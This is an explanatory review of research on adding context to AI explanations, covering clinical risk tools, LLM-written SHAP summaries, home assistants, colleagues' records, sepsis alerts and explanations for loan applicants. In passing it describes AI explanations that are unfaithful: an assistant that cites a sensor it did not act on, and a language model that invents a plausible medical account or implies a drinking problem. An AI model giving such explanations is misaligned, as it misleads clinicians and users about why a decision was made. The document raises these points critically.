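Doctors who receive a risk score often have to look up what it means for treatment. Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023), in *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*, built a system that looks some of this up for them. It estimates whether someone newly diagnosed with type-2 diabetes will develop chronic kidney disease within a year, and adds passages from a clinical guideline. The team designed it for primary care doctors, especially less experienced ones, because interviews suggested this group would benefit most.

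They began with insurance claims and health records from a database of over 5 million people, and selected patients aged 19 to 64 at their first diabetes diagnosis. They trained several models on these patients and chose a neural network. Its inputs were each patient's earlier diagnoses, age group and sex. They then used SHAP to attribute each patient's risk to these inputs.

Next, the system filled in templates to produce questions about the patient. For example, if high blood pressure had contributed to the risk, one question was what could be done for it. The system answered some questions, such as which diagnoses were most frequent, directly from the patient's records. For others, it searched 2,379 sentences from the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guidelines.

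The search used BERT, an early language model, or one of four variants trained on scientific and medical text. BERT matches patterns of wording, so it sometimes returned a passage about a drug when the question concerned a disease. To prevent this, the team used a medical dictionary to tag diseases, drugs and other terms, and filtered out passages of the wrong type. They also used a hierarchy of diseases, so that advice about a broad group could count as an answer about one disease within it. A separate component compared numbers, because advice for patients whose A1C, a measure of average blood sugar, is above 10% does not apply to someone at 7%.

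The doctor saw the results on one screen. An example screen shows a 66.35% risk of kidney disease, the factors behind this figure, and a question about high blood pressure, answered with a guideline passage and its source.

The search worked much better for drugs than for diseases.

| Questions | Search method | First passage relevant | Share of first five relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 about diseases | BERT alone | 46.8% | 38.2% |
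| 71 about diseases | BERT with medical knowledge | 46.7% | 41.9% |
| 6 about drugs | BERT alone | 91.0% | 75.1% |
| 6 about drugs | BERT with medical knowledge | 90.0% | 86.3% |

For diseases, the top-ranked passage was irrelevant more than half the time, and adding medical knowledge improved only the passages ranked below it. No variant found more than about 40% of the relevant passages in its first ten results. One reason is that a diabetes guideline contains little about many of these patients' other conditions but mentions diabetes drugs by name. The component that compared numbers answered 78% of 18 test questions correctly. Its reported errors were all false positives, so a doctor could have seen advice for a range the patient was not in.

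One member of the team decided which passages counted as relevant, and a clinical expert checked only some of these decisions. Language models have also improved since BERT, so a current system would probably find the right passage more often. But it would usually write its own answer, whereas this one copied sentences that a doctor could look up in the guideline.

### What the expert panel valued

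Four clinicians each tried the system with three patients, imagining they were about to treat someone they had not met. All four valued seeing the risk of kidney disease together with the patient's other conditions and the relevant recommendations. The guideline passages were especially useful when they contained something new. A passage about coeliac disease and abdominal pain in people with diabetes surprised one clinician, who said they had learned from it.

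The clinicians also wanted a lot of information that the system did not provide, including which risk factors they could change, whether any current medication might harm the kidneys, and when the patient had received each diagnosis. Chari and colleagues sorted the comments into 12 themes and judged that their guideline questions could address six of them. The six did not include suggesting specific actions to reduce the risk, although most clinicians in the hospital project described earlier had asked for such suggestions.

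Which context is useful also depends on the visit. According to a clinical expert who advised the team, a doctor meeting a patient for the first time wants to understand the causes of the risk. With a returning patient, the doctor is more interested in what has changed since the last visit and whether treatment has worked.

These sessions are good evidence of what clinicians look for, but they don't show whether guideline passages improve care, because nobody measured the clinicians' decisions or gave them a version without the passages for comparison.

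### Letting a language model supply the background

A language model can also supply medical background without searching a guideline. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes a software package that sends SHAP values and charts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, together with notes from the developer. The notes give readable names and units for the inputs of the model being explained, the model's purpose, the language to use, and whether the reader is a specialist.

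They tried it with a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests, age and sex. Only seven people took part, five laypeople and two doctors. Participants used a five-point scale to rate how understandable three kinds of explanation were.

| Explanation | Laypeople | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart and general text | 2.64 | 3.9 |
| Chart and contextual text | 3.28 | 4.2 |

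Most of the laypeople's improvement came from adding any text at all. Even with contextual text, their average was only slightly above the middle of the scale. Some valued reading the explanation in their own language. The doctors could already interpret the charts and preferred shorter text.

With so few participants, the results do little more than justify a larger study. They are also participants' own ratings. The laypeople's confidence that they had understood the model's reasoning rose from 1.6 with the chart to 3.8 with the contextual text, but the study did not test whether they had.

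The sample text about one patient gives a reason to test this. It correctly mentions alcohol use as a possible cause of a high level of GGT, a liver enzyme, but the model had no information about whether this patient drank. A reader could easily conclude that the AI had detected a drinking problem.

### Facts about the user's own life

A home assistant can base an explanation on what it knows about the user. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* compared two sources of this knowledge, earlier conversations and live sensor data. The participants, 140 adults in the United States with an average age of 66, followed illustrated scenes with recorded speech. In the scenes, an assistant called Robin gave Arthur, an older man living alone, reminders and warnings and then explained them.

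In one scene, Robin reminds Arthur to take out the rubbish. One explanation cites his stated preference for doing this on Thursday mornings after breakfast, and the other cites a kitchen motion sensor and a sensor that shows the bin is full. Four of the scenes were routine reminders like this one, and four were emergencies such as a fire hazard or a health incident. Everyone saw each scene with both explanations.

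For emergencies, participants rated explanations with sensor data higher on six of seven measures. Trust rose by 0.25 points and satisfaction with the explanation by 0.39 on five-point scales, while intention to use such an assistant rose by 0.55 on a seven-point scale. The seventh measure, how empathetic Robin seemed, did not change significantly. For routine reminders, the source of the facts made no significant difference to any of the other six measures. Some participants said sensor data were easier to verify, although others worried about being monitored.

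The wording also affected the ratings when the facts stayed the same. Warm, polite explanations scored higher than blunt ones on every measure except how intelligent Robin seemed. Switching from conversations to sensor data raised trust by 0.31 points when Robin spoke in a reserved, factual way, but made almost no difference when Robin was enthusiastic. If an experiment changes the tone and the facts together, researchers could therefore easily attribute an effect to the wrong one.

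All these results are participants' opinions about scenes. Even reliance on Robin was measured by questionnaire, so the study cannot show whether sensor data would help someone respond to a real fire or recognise a false alarm.

The design also raises a question about faithfulness. The researchers deliberately chose scenes in which either explanation would be believable, whereas a real assistant would have acted on particular data. The paper recommends citing current, observable evidence for urgent alerts, which is sensible if that evidence triggered the alert. If Robin had sent the alert because of something Arthur said last week, citing a sensor would give a better-rated but false explanation.

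A person's circumstances also include what they already know and, at work, how colleagues have handled similar cases. *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (Liu, Li and Briskin, 2026) proposes a system that would keep a model of its reader and adapt as the reader asks questions. Its example is an article on research suggesting that coffee may reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes. General readers would learn how compounds in coffee might affect the body's use of insulin, health professionals would see the size of the effect, and researchers would get the study's methods.

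The paper includes no user study of this proposal. It acknowledges that a language model that remembers earlier conversations may be unable to distinguish what someone knows from what they have misunderstood. The system could ask questions to find out, but this would interrupt the explanation.

### Turning the facts into a story

A story is difficult to compare with a plain explanation because it often contains different facts. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) therefore generated both from the same list of facts and kept their lengths within 10% of each other. The texts explained causal graphs (diagrams with arrows from causes to effects), not AI outputs, so the results are only indirect evidence about explanations of AI.

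One graph showed how private tutoring affects students' test scores, both directly and through sleep, independent study and test anxiety. The other showed how interest rates affect inflation and unemployment. The direct texts stated the relationships one by one, while the stories presented them as a sequence of events involving a fictional character with a practical goal. The 240 participants all saw both graphs, half with direct texts and half with stories, and answered six multiple-choice questions.

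Story readers answered 91.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 87.9% for the others. One statistical model gave an odds ratio of 1.55, where a value above 1 means story readers had higher odds of answering correctly. But the 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 7.10, so the story could have been a substantial disadvantage or a large advantage. A second model, which estimated the average effect across the whole group, gave 1.89 with an interval of 1.02 to 3.48. Deng and colleagues had designated the first model as the main test, so the overall result is inconclusive. The questions were also too easy for the results to be very informative, since more than three quarters of participants got all six right.

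The clearest gain was on questions about holding an intermediate step constant. For example, if tutoring affects how long students sleep, and sleep affects their scores, then comparing only students who sleep equally long removes part of tutoring's total effect. In the second model, story readers scored 9.1 percentage points higher on these questions (interval 3.1 to 15.1). The main model was again inconclusive, and the test contained only two such questions. Deng and colleagues suggest that a sequence of events may help people remember the intermediate steps, but they have not tested this.

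Participants also rated their experience on seven-point scales. Stories made them feel more present in the situation (5.77 versus 5.22), but did not significantly change how vivid they found the text, how much effort it took or how much they trusted the model. The stories therefore most strongly affected how reading them felt, and the evidence that they improved understanding was much weaker.

### When people turn to a story

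Deng and colleagues then watched 24 other people use a graph, a direct text and a story in whatever order they liked. The tasks concerned tutoring, fertiliser for rice and stock levels in a supply chain. People chose what to look at based on what they still needed to know.

| What people needed | Where they tended to look |
|---|---|
| An overview of what affects what | The graph and its numbers |
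| Whether an effect was positive or negative, and under what conditions | The direct text |
| What an unfamiliar term meant, or why one thing affected another | The story |
| Which of several competing effects was stronger | Often none of the three was enough, and some asked for a way to hold other factors constant |

All 24 participants used the graph or its numbers to orient themselves, and 20 used the direct text to check details. The researchers counted 23 who either used the story or recognised its value, so fewer than 23 may have used it. One participant never opened the story.

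Another participant did not understand why a larger leaf area affected "lodging" (rice plants falling over) until they read the story. The same person complained that the stories contained too much unnecessary information, and seven participants in total found the characters or plot distracting. Length, repetition or technical terms in the texts bothered 22 of the 24 participants. People often looked for a keyword or read only the last paragraph.

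Fifteen people also linked their choice to how well they knew the subject. They relied more on the graph and their own knowledge for tutoring, and more on text for rice and supply chains. When the model contradicted their experience, some looked for outside evidence.

When interviewers asked people to describe an ideal explanation, 21 wanted a short one first, with more detail on request or as the situation changed. Both this preference and people's behaviour suggest that a story works better as an option for unfamiliar material than as a replacement for a direct explanation.

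### Starting from what people already believe

An explanation can also draw on what its readers already think about a subject. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to fake product reviews. Ten people, all with university degrees, thought aloud while judging whether reviews were genuine. They tended to trust short, simple reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, and were suspicious of long descriptions, contradictions, repeated recommendations and professional-looking photos.

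The researchers gave ChatGPT these clues and asked it to classify a review as real or fake, name at least two or three clues, say how a person would interpret each one, and explain how it had influenced the classification. They then used a second prompt to turn the result into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" for shoppers. One explanation included the detail that a reviewer had bought the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son.

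They then asked 166 people to compare these explanations with highlighted words for six reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanation much better), ratings averaged 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with the decision. Participants also found the written explanations more persuasive and less demanding, though some thought they were too long. Several suggested combining the two formats.

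The preference is clear, but it is hard to say what caused it. The highlights came from a different classifier, so the two explanations did not describe the same system. The study also did not test a written explanation without the interviewees' clues, so participants may simply have preferred sentences to coloured words. Ratings for satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, so participants were probably expressing one general preference rather than separate judgements. The study did not measure whether participants became better at recognising fake reviews.

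People's beliefs about a subject can also be wrong. One interviewee thought fake reviews were long and polished until some of the examples proved otherwise. An explanation based on a mistaken belief will sound sensible to people who share it, and may strengthen a belief that makes them easier to deceive.

### When true context misleads

The prompt for fake reviews was not designed to reproduce how the classifier reached its decision. It listed professional photos as a possible clue, although the only input was the text of the review. The contradiction about the two presents was in the text, where any reader could check it, but this does not establish that it caused the classification.

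Naveed and colleagues argue that faithfulness to the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to help people make sense of a decision. Participants found the highlights arbitrary, even though they came from a method designed to reflect the classifier's calculation. But Naveed and colleagues also warn about persuasive explanations with no connection to what the model did. They therefore propose two standards. "Model-fit" is whether an explanation makes the system's decision understandable and checkable, and "world-fit" is whether it connects the decision to evidence that people can recognise and assess.

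How closely an explanation needs to match how the model works depends on what the reader is doing. A doctor deciding how to treat high blood pressure can use a guideline passage regardless of how the model calculated the risk of kidney disease. But to decide whether to believe that risk estimate, the doctor needs to know what the model based it on.

For example, clinicians on the diabetes panel wanted to see a patient's latest kidney test result beside the prediction, but the model did not use test results as inputs. A doctor who knows this can treat a poor result as new evidence and raise their estimate of the risk, but one who assumes the model has already counted it may leave the estimate unchanged, even though the result is correct and relevant.

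Context can also hide a fault in the model. One clinician on the panel asked how a skull fracture could increase the risk of kidney disease. The association might have been a coincidence in the data, or the fracture might have been a proxy for something else, such as a long stay in hospital. Either possibility is a reason to check the prediction more closely. A language model asked to explain the connection could produce a plausible medical account that removes this doubt. This is especially dangerous when the prediction is wrong, because a persuasive explanation can make people less accurate.

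### Checking where the added facts come from

The simplest safeguard is to label the source of each fact. Chari, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Clinical Context for User-Centered Explainability*, labelled whole answers by source in an earlier version of the diabetes system.

| Doctor's question | Answer in brief | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the model predict a high risk? | The factors with the largest attributions | Algorithm |
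| What should I do if A1C is above 10%? | Consider starting insulin early | Guidelines |
| Are GLP-1 drugs an option for this patient? | They can slow diabetic kidney disease, the patient's risk is 0.83, and the patient is likely to tolerate them | Guidelines |

The third answer needs more than one label. The effect on kidney disease came from the guidelines, but the risk of 0.83 came from the model. The conclusion that this patient would tolerate the drug was inferred from the patient's diagnoses and the guidelines. Labelling each statement would let a doctor see which one to question.

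Software can check text written by a language model against a list of permitted facts. Deng and colleagues' system calculates what follows from the causal graph and records every relationship, number and limitation in what they call a fact ledger. It generates the direct text or story from this ledger, then uses fixed rules to check for wrong numbers, reversed effects, missing facts and unsupported causal claims. Finally, researchers read the text to check that it does not present fictional details as real.

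A similar check could flag the liver explanation's mention of alcohol, which was not an input. Instead of using such a check, ContextualSHAP instructed the language model to present results as predictions rather than diagnoses. The instructions also explained the chart symbols, because early versions had confused the average prediction with the patient's own. Neither instruction covered causes missing from the data.

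A ledger is only as reliable as its entries. Deng and colleagues could fill theirs from the causal graph because they were explaining the graph itself. For an AI prediction, the entries would have to come from the system's records or from a method such as SHAP, which may be only an approximation.

Developers can also test whether a cited fact affected the output. For example, they could replay one of Robin's alerts without the sensor reading and see whether Robin still sends it. If so, the alert did not depend on that reading alone. For the fake review, they could remove the contradiction about the presents and have the language model classify the text again. If the answer stayed the same, the contradiction could still have contributed to the original answer, because the review's repetitive praise might have been enough without it. Developers would also need to run each version several times,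 since the answers can vary.

Naveed and colleagues recommend combining tests of the model with tests of the reader, but did neither. Readers should be able to work out why the evidence supports the decision and object when it does not. Testing this requires examples in which the AI is wrong. ChatGPT classified every review in their study correctly, so participants could believe all its explanations without making a mistake.

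## Showing how colleagues have used the system's advice

Some of the facts a worker needs are known only to colleagues who have handled similar cases, and are in neither the model nor a published guideline. In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) proposed showing these facts beside an AI system's advice, which they called "social transparency".

Their example is a salesperson who has to offer a client a price for security software. An AI tool recommends $100 and lists the inputs that mattered most, such as the product's cost and the sales quota. In the version in *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024), the salesperson trusts the tool and makes a bid, but the client finds the price too high and walks out. Even a perfectly faithful explanation might not prevent this, because the model has no information about a pandemic that has since cut clients' budgets.

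With social transparency, the salesperson would also see that more than 65% of colleagues had rejected the recommended price. One of them, a director called Jess, had sold the software at a loss because of the budget cuts.

### Who did what, when and why

The content of these records came from four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies. The participants sketched screens for several AI systems and discussed what they would want to know about the other users. They settled on "4W": who did what, when and why.

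Ehsan and colleagues left the technical details open, so the third column of the table shows one possible way to collect the records. The ranks, where 1 is most important, come from later interviews.

| Element | What the scenario showed | How a system could record it | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Whether the colleague accepted the price and made the sale | Log the choice and add the result from sales records | 1.90 |
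| Why | A comment on the reasons | Ask the colleague to type it | 1.97 |
| Who | Name, job title and photo | Use the login | 3.03 |
| When | The date of the decision | Add it automatically | 3.10 |

Results need careful interpretation even when the log is accurate. For example, a sale at a discount does not show whether the client would have paid full price.

The screen began with a summary of how many colleagues had sold at the recommended price, followed by three individual records. People in pilot sessions found this too cluttered to take in at once, so the interviewers later revealed it piece by piece. A real tool might hold thousands of records, so Ehsan et al. suggest summaries, filters and a way for users to define which past cases count as similar. They also recommend flagging changes to the AI, since colleagues may have been responding to an older version.

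### How people used the records

Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 29 people from six companies who used, designed or built AI systems. Fewer than a third were sellers, and most of the others worked in cybersecurity or healthcare. Each person played the salesperson. They saw the AI's recommendation and explanation and named a price, then saw the colleagues' records and named a final price.

Twenty-six of the 29 lowered their price, and the average price fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Twenty-four became more confident, and average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10.

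The records clearly influenced people, but nobody can tell whether the new prices were better, because there was no real client, no correct price and no comparison group. The prices also became much more alike, with the standard deviation falling from $57.20 to $15.80. Perhaps everyone had learned the same useful fact or had just followed the director.

Ehsan and colleagues describe the study as formative, meaning they used it to develop the idea, not to measure its effect. In 2024, Ehsan and Riedl cited the same interviews as evidence that the records helped people calibrate their trust in AI. That claim is too strong for a study based on a scenario. The participants worked with real AI systems, but they saw only a picture of this pricing tool.

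### What a feature attribution leaves out

The interviews are better evidence of what people would look for in such records. Participants often mentioned "crew knowledge", the informal knowledge a team gains through experience, such as a particular client's habits. A feature attribution cannot show a circumstance that was not among the model's inputs.

People also compared cases. One seller read why a colleague had charged less, decided the circumstances were different, and wanted to move this growing client closer to the more profitable price. Others would have contacted the colleague to learn more. Some already did something similar at work. A cybersecurity employee said colleagues messaged each other to ask what they had done with the AI's alerts.

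The records could also make it easier to reject bad advice. Most participants had to use AI at work, and overruling it often meant time-consuming reports and reviews. They felt safer overruling it if they could point to someone senior who had done the same.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a real dispute over a sepsis alert for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told a nurse, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter and refused, because her kidneys might not cope with the fluid. A doctor stepped in and ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without extra fluid.

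An attribution might have shown why the alert appeared, but the two nurses disagreed about the treatment. An earlier record of staff withholding fluids from a dialysis patient could have supported Hart's objection. But Hart noticed the problem by examining the patient, and a colleague's record cannot replace that examination.

Ehsan et al. suggest that records of how colleagues have used the system's advice be kept separate from the technical explanation, so that users can tell whether they are relying on the AI or on a colleague.

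### The nurses who relayed Sepsis Watch alerts

Staff using Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital supplied the missing context by telephone. The system estimates whether patients in the emergency department will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, within four hours. A specialised nurse monitors the scores remotely and phones the emergency doctor about patients at high risk. The doctor decides whether to treat them.

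The system gives no reasons for its scores. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), who helped develop and evaluate it, write in *The Human Body is a Black Box* that they did not make explaining the model a priority, because hospitals follow standard guidelines for treating sepsis whatever its cause. They were more concerned about alarm fatigue. An earlier system had produced over 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications. To try to avoid repeating this, they had a nurse screen the new system's alerts.

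Doctors still wanted to know the reasons for a patient's score. Only about one in five patients flagged as high risk would develop sepsis, and some looked well when the nurse called. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. Doctors sometimes asked nurses to explain a score, but the nurses could not, and one said, "I don't know exactly why the app is populating them that way."

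The nurses found a solution the designers had not planned. Before phoning the doctor, they read the patient's chart so they could answer questions. A nurse might mention that the patient had come in with a cough and had already received antibiotics. This gave the doctor reasons to consider sepsis, though these were not necessarily the factors the model had used.

People also learned about the system by using it. One doctor had noticed that ordering blood cultures seemed to trigger a call an hour later, and concluded that the model gave them a lot of weight. Such a call was little help to someone who had ordered the test because they already suspected an infection. Several doctors asked for feedback on patients whose sepsis they had missed and the system had caught. The nurses, who had received data on the programme's results, were more positive about it than the doctors.

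Doctors found the phone calls relaying the alerts disruptive, and nurses sometimes delayed calling until the chart contained more information. After the interviews, the team gave nurses more space for written comments and stopped requiring calls about patients for whom the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call the nurses' efforts "repair work" because the new system had disrupted the usual relationships between staff. Nurses had to tell doctors, who outranked them, about risks the doctors might not have noticed. They grouped their calls and avoided phoning just before a shift change. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals often overlook and undervalue this work.

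Interviews and more than 30 hours of observation in a working hospital show that people needed reasons and that somebody had to spend time finding them. But nobody compared calls that included details from the chart with calls that did not, so we do not know whether the nurses' explanations improved treatment. Four of Sandhu's 15 interviewees had also helped design the programme, which may have made the accounts more favourable.

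### Time to read and someone to ask

Records and explanations are useful only if staff have time for them. A nurse at another hospital told Scientific American that about half the alerts from its central monitoring team were false alarms. Hospital policy required bedside staff to check every one, which took them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Adding three colleagues' comments to each alert could take up even more of their time.

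Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that official rules matter only as far as they become part of everyday work, which depends strongly on informal conversation. Management therefore cannot solve the problem just by telling people to read and write comments. In Herrmann's examples from predictive maintenance, where AI forecasts when machines will need repairs, specialists interpret the output together, then adapt their workflows and refine the rules for improving the system.

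Herrmann calls this "keeping the organization in the loop" and expects the effort it takes to be most worthwhile in companies that want continuous improvement. The case studies show different ways to organise the work but do not measure how much people's decisions improve.

A respected colleague can also help people learn a system. At Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, a wound-care nurse who proposed an AI tool for predicting bedsores now trains other nurses to use it. The group's digital chief attributes the tool's high adoption partly to this nurse's enthusiasm. High adoption does not show that nurses rely on the tool appropriately, though, because an enthusiastic trainer could also persuade them to follow bad predictions.

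### Copying colleagues

Several of the people Ehsan and colleagues interviewed worried that workers would follow the majority, a friend or a senior colleague. One considered this especially dangerous in hiring.

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) measured how seeing another person's judgement beside the AI's affects people's decisions. In their first experiment, 428 people classified film reviews as positive or negative. Those who always saw a second opinion accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. Their accuracy did not change significantly, and they took longer. A second experiment, with 516 people, produced similar results even when the researchers attributed the second opinion to another AI.

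One response is to show colleagues' views only when someone asks for them. In a third experiment, with 336 people, those who had requested a second opinion at least once accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. This happened only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. The evidence is weaker than that from the first two experiments because people chose whether to ask.

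Participants in these experiments saw only a stranger's judgement, without a reason, job title or result. A reason might help a reader see that a colleague's case was different, as it did for the seller with the growing client. A job title might instead encourage people to copy the boss.

### Privacy and flattering reasons

Records of how staff have used the system's advice can help colleagues, but managers can also use them to monitor staff. One cybersecurity analyst valued the records for investigating attacks, but warned that they would be harmful in an organisation that liked to watch its staff. Participants suggested showing job titles instead of names, or only group totals. Some thought each team should decide for itself.

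*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) shows that being watched can change the decisions people make. Almog hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings helped determine who would be invited back at double the pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

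| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The evaluators saw anonymised profiles, so removing names may not be enough if the record still affects someone's pay. Telling workers that the evaluator knew about their strong track record did not help either.

People may also write reasons that make them look good. The share of the freelancers who wanted feedback to emphasise confidence in their own judgement more than doubled when the feedback was going to show their AI use publicly on their profiles. A salesperson might write "I know this client well" after rejecting a price on a hunch. Some doctors in the hospital feared being sued if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis, which would give them a reason to word any record defensively.

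Showing the result of a decision beside the reason given for it is a partial check, although a bad decision can turn out well by luck. Colleagues would probably be more honest if the people who decide on pay and promotion could not see the records. But some participants wanted the records because they would make colleagues accountable, and an organisation may not be able to have both honesty and accountability.

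### Who writes the comments

Writing a comment takes work that mostly benefits someone else. A designer of cancer-care systems told Ehsan and colleagues that it was very hard to get busy oncologists to give feedback to a system. Comments can also contain confidential details about clients or patients, so someone may have to check them.

Some teams already consider the effort worthwhile. One cybersecurity team kept a history of false alarms by hand, and another group of colleagues shared notes on individual clients. A company could reduce the work by logging the other three elements automatically and asking for a reason only when someone rejects the AI's advice. The records would then contain mostly reasons for distrusting the system, so the company would also need to ask for comments on a sample of accepted recommendations.

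## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Someone who uses an AI system at work can overrule it or ask a colleague about it. A person refused a loan, a benefit or a job because of such a system did not choose it and usually never sees it. They may want to understand the refusal, challenge it or get a different result next time, and they need different information for each.

### What affected people ask

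In *Information that matters* (2025), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues let 24 people with little or no experience of AI ask questions about a system that could affect people like them. Half discussed a program designed to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work from facts such as age, education and nationality. Counsellors at Austria's public employment agency would have used its predictions to decide what support to offer. The agency put the program on hold in 2021 because of privacy objections, before using it on anyone. The other half discussed a wristband for older people that raises an alarm when the wearer falls and also records sleep, movement and eating.

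Fifteen of the participants were job-seekers, retired people or others such systems might affect. The other nine were job counsellors, care workers and a doctor. Everyone had to vote on whether to adopt the system. They had 15 minutes to ask anything they liked, then another 15 with a shortened version of the XAI question bank, while a researcher answered from prepared information.

| Subject | Questions | Example |
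|---|---|---|
| The system itself | 187 | Which facts about a person does it consider? |
| Its use | 89 | How will it affect conversations between counsellors and job-seekers? |
| Its background | 69 | Why does the agency want it? |
| Its data | 43 | Where did the training data come from? |

The totals overstate people's spontaneous interest in technical details, because many questions about the system and most questions about data came only after people had seen the question bank. But people did ask about the inputs without prompting. Of the 31 questions about inputs, 28 concerned the employment program, which used facts that people might consider unfair to use.

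People also asked how they could correct a mistake and what the agency hoped to achieve. One job-seeker wanted to see any analysis of themselves and asked, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?" The original question bank covers how a system works but not why an organisation wants it or how to object to it.

The answers changed some people's minds. One counsellor learned that an input called "regional labour market" also stood in for where a person lived, and called this discriminatory. Five people voted for the employment program, six voted against it and one declined to vote, while 11 of 12 people supported the wristband. After the answers, four people felt they understood their system better and six felt they understood it less well. Some people had discovered that they knew less than they thought, so feeling less sure is not necessarily a failure.

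Schmude and colleagues draw five implications for people who design explanations:

- Needs vary between systems, and the existing question bank should include more about a system's use and background.
- People may need to know why an organisation is introducing a system.
- Some people will show no interest because they feel unable to understand the system or powerless to influence it.
- Answering people's own questions lets them continue until they know enough for their purpose. They may still need guidance on what to ask, or help from someone they trust, and researchers should ask how much they learned as well as whether they feel they understand.
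- Similar questions can call for different answers. Someone who asks how often a system makes mistakes may want an error rate, or may want to know whether the organisation cares about the people it gets wrong.

Participants in the study were voting on a proposal, not contesting a decision, so none of them had lost anything. They asked only six questions about how a system would handle a particular case. Someone who had just been refused a loan would probably ask about their own case much sooner.

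### Changes a person can make

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for an application to be approved, but a refused applicant needs to know what they can do now. A suggested change is useful if it is within the person's power, they can afford it, and it will still lead to approval when they reapply.

Suppose the loan applicant from the earlier example applies in December, after missing one payment in March and another in September. The bank counts payments missed in the last 12 months and approves applicants who score 0 or above. This applicant scores −1.3.

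| Suggestion | New score | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Have no missed payments | 0.3 | Nobody can undo them |
| Earn €56,000 in the same job | 0 | Few people can get a rise of €26,000 |
| Stay in the job until they have been there 16 years | 0, if both missed payments still counted | It would take 13 years |
| Reapply in April | −0.5 | The September payment still counts |
| Reapply in October | 0.3 | The applicant must miss no more payments and keep a similar job and income |

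The scores for April and October leave out the extra months in the job, which add less than 0.1. For most people in this position, waiting until October is the only realistic option, but the bank has to add this advice because the model doesn't provide it.

Whether someone can wait depends on why they want the loan. A ten-month wait may be only a nuisance to someone who wants a new kitchen, but someone who needs a car to get to work could lose their job. The bank would have to ask, since the application doesn't show what the loan is for.

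Advice can also go out of date. If the applicant misses another payment before October, their score will be −0.5. If they move to a new job that pays €29,000, it will be −0.05, because their years in the job return to zero. The bank might also change its model. If a new version lowered every score by 0.4, the applicant could do everything the bank suggested and still end up with −0.1. Suggestions that bring the score to exactly 0 leave no margin for such changes, so the bank should prefer ones that bring it above 0 and say how long they are likely to hold. It could also promise to honour its advice for a year, but it would then take on some risk if economic conditions got worse.

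Sometimes people cannot change the factors that led to a decision about them. If a job-seeker has a low score because of their age or nationality, it does not help them to learn that someone younger or of another nationality would have scored higher. The explanation should instead state plainly that no change within their power would be enough, and tell them how to ask a person to review the decision.

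The user studies described earlier suggest that people want this kind of advice but may mistake it for the reasons behind the decision, so a bank should present the two separately. None of these studies checked whether people who followed the advice succeeded when they applied again, which is what matters most to the applicant.

### Why reasons may not reveal a mistake

An explanation can describe a model's calculation accurately even when the decision is wrong. Suppose the bank recorded both missed payments by mistake. Missed payments would still have lowered the score most, but an applicant told only this might assume they had forgotten a payment. If the explanation gave the dates, the applicant could check them against their bank statements. Correcting both entries would raise the score to 0.3 and reverse the decision.

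Different mistakes require different evidence, and a feature attribution provides little of it.

| What may be wrong | What would help the applicant to notice |
|---|---|
| The data | The recorded values, their dates and where they came from |
| The calculation | The rule the bank says it uses, and the result of applying it |
| The meaning of an input | What the input stands for, such as a region standing in for a home address |
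| The treatment of a group | Results for many applicants, including how often people in each group are refused |
| The fit with this person's circumstances | Someone at the bank who will listen and can depart from the score |

Discrimination is especially hard to detect from a single explanation. Suppose the bank approves 80% of the men who would repay their loans and 60% of the women who would. The model does not use sex as an input, but it gives so much weight to years in the current job that it penalises people who have taken time out to raise children. Each refused woman might receive a faithful explanation that mentions her short time in the job. She could find this reasonable, and she would learn nothing from it about the other women. Somebody has to compare the results across applicants, and usually only the bank or a regulator has the data.

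An applicant can also make the opposite mistake. They may see that their postcode lowered the score and conclude that the bank discriminated against them, when the postcode reflected something relevant, such as the flood risk to a house offered as security. The attribution shows that the postcode affected the score, but whether the bank should have used it depends on the law and the purpose of the loan.

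Attributions may not help people much, even when the decision is sound. Schmude and colleagues describe earlier research on a financial robo-adviser, a program that recommends investments. SHAP explanations neither increased users' understanding nor helped them judge how far to trust the program.

### A refused phone contract

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people some right to an explanation. When an organisation makes a decision about them solely by automated means, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the decision is based on a contract or the person's consent, they can also give their point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

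In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what this information must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, it cited trade secrets and disclosed little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

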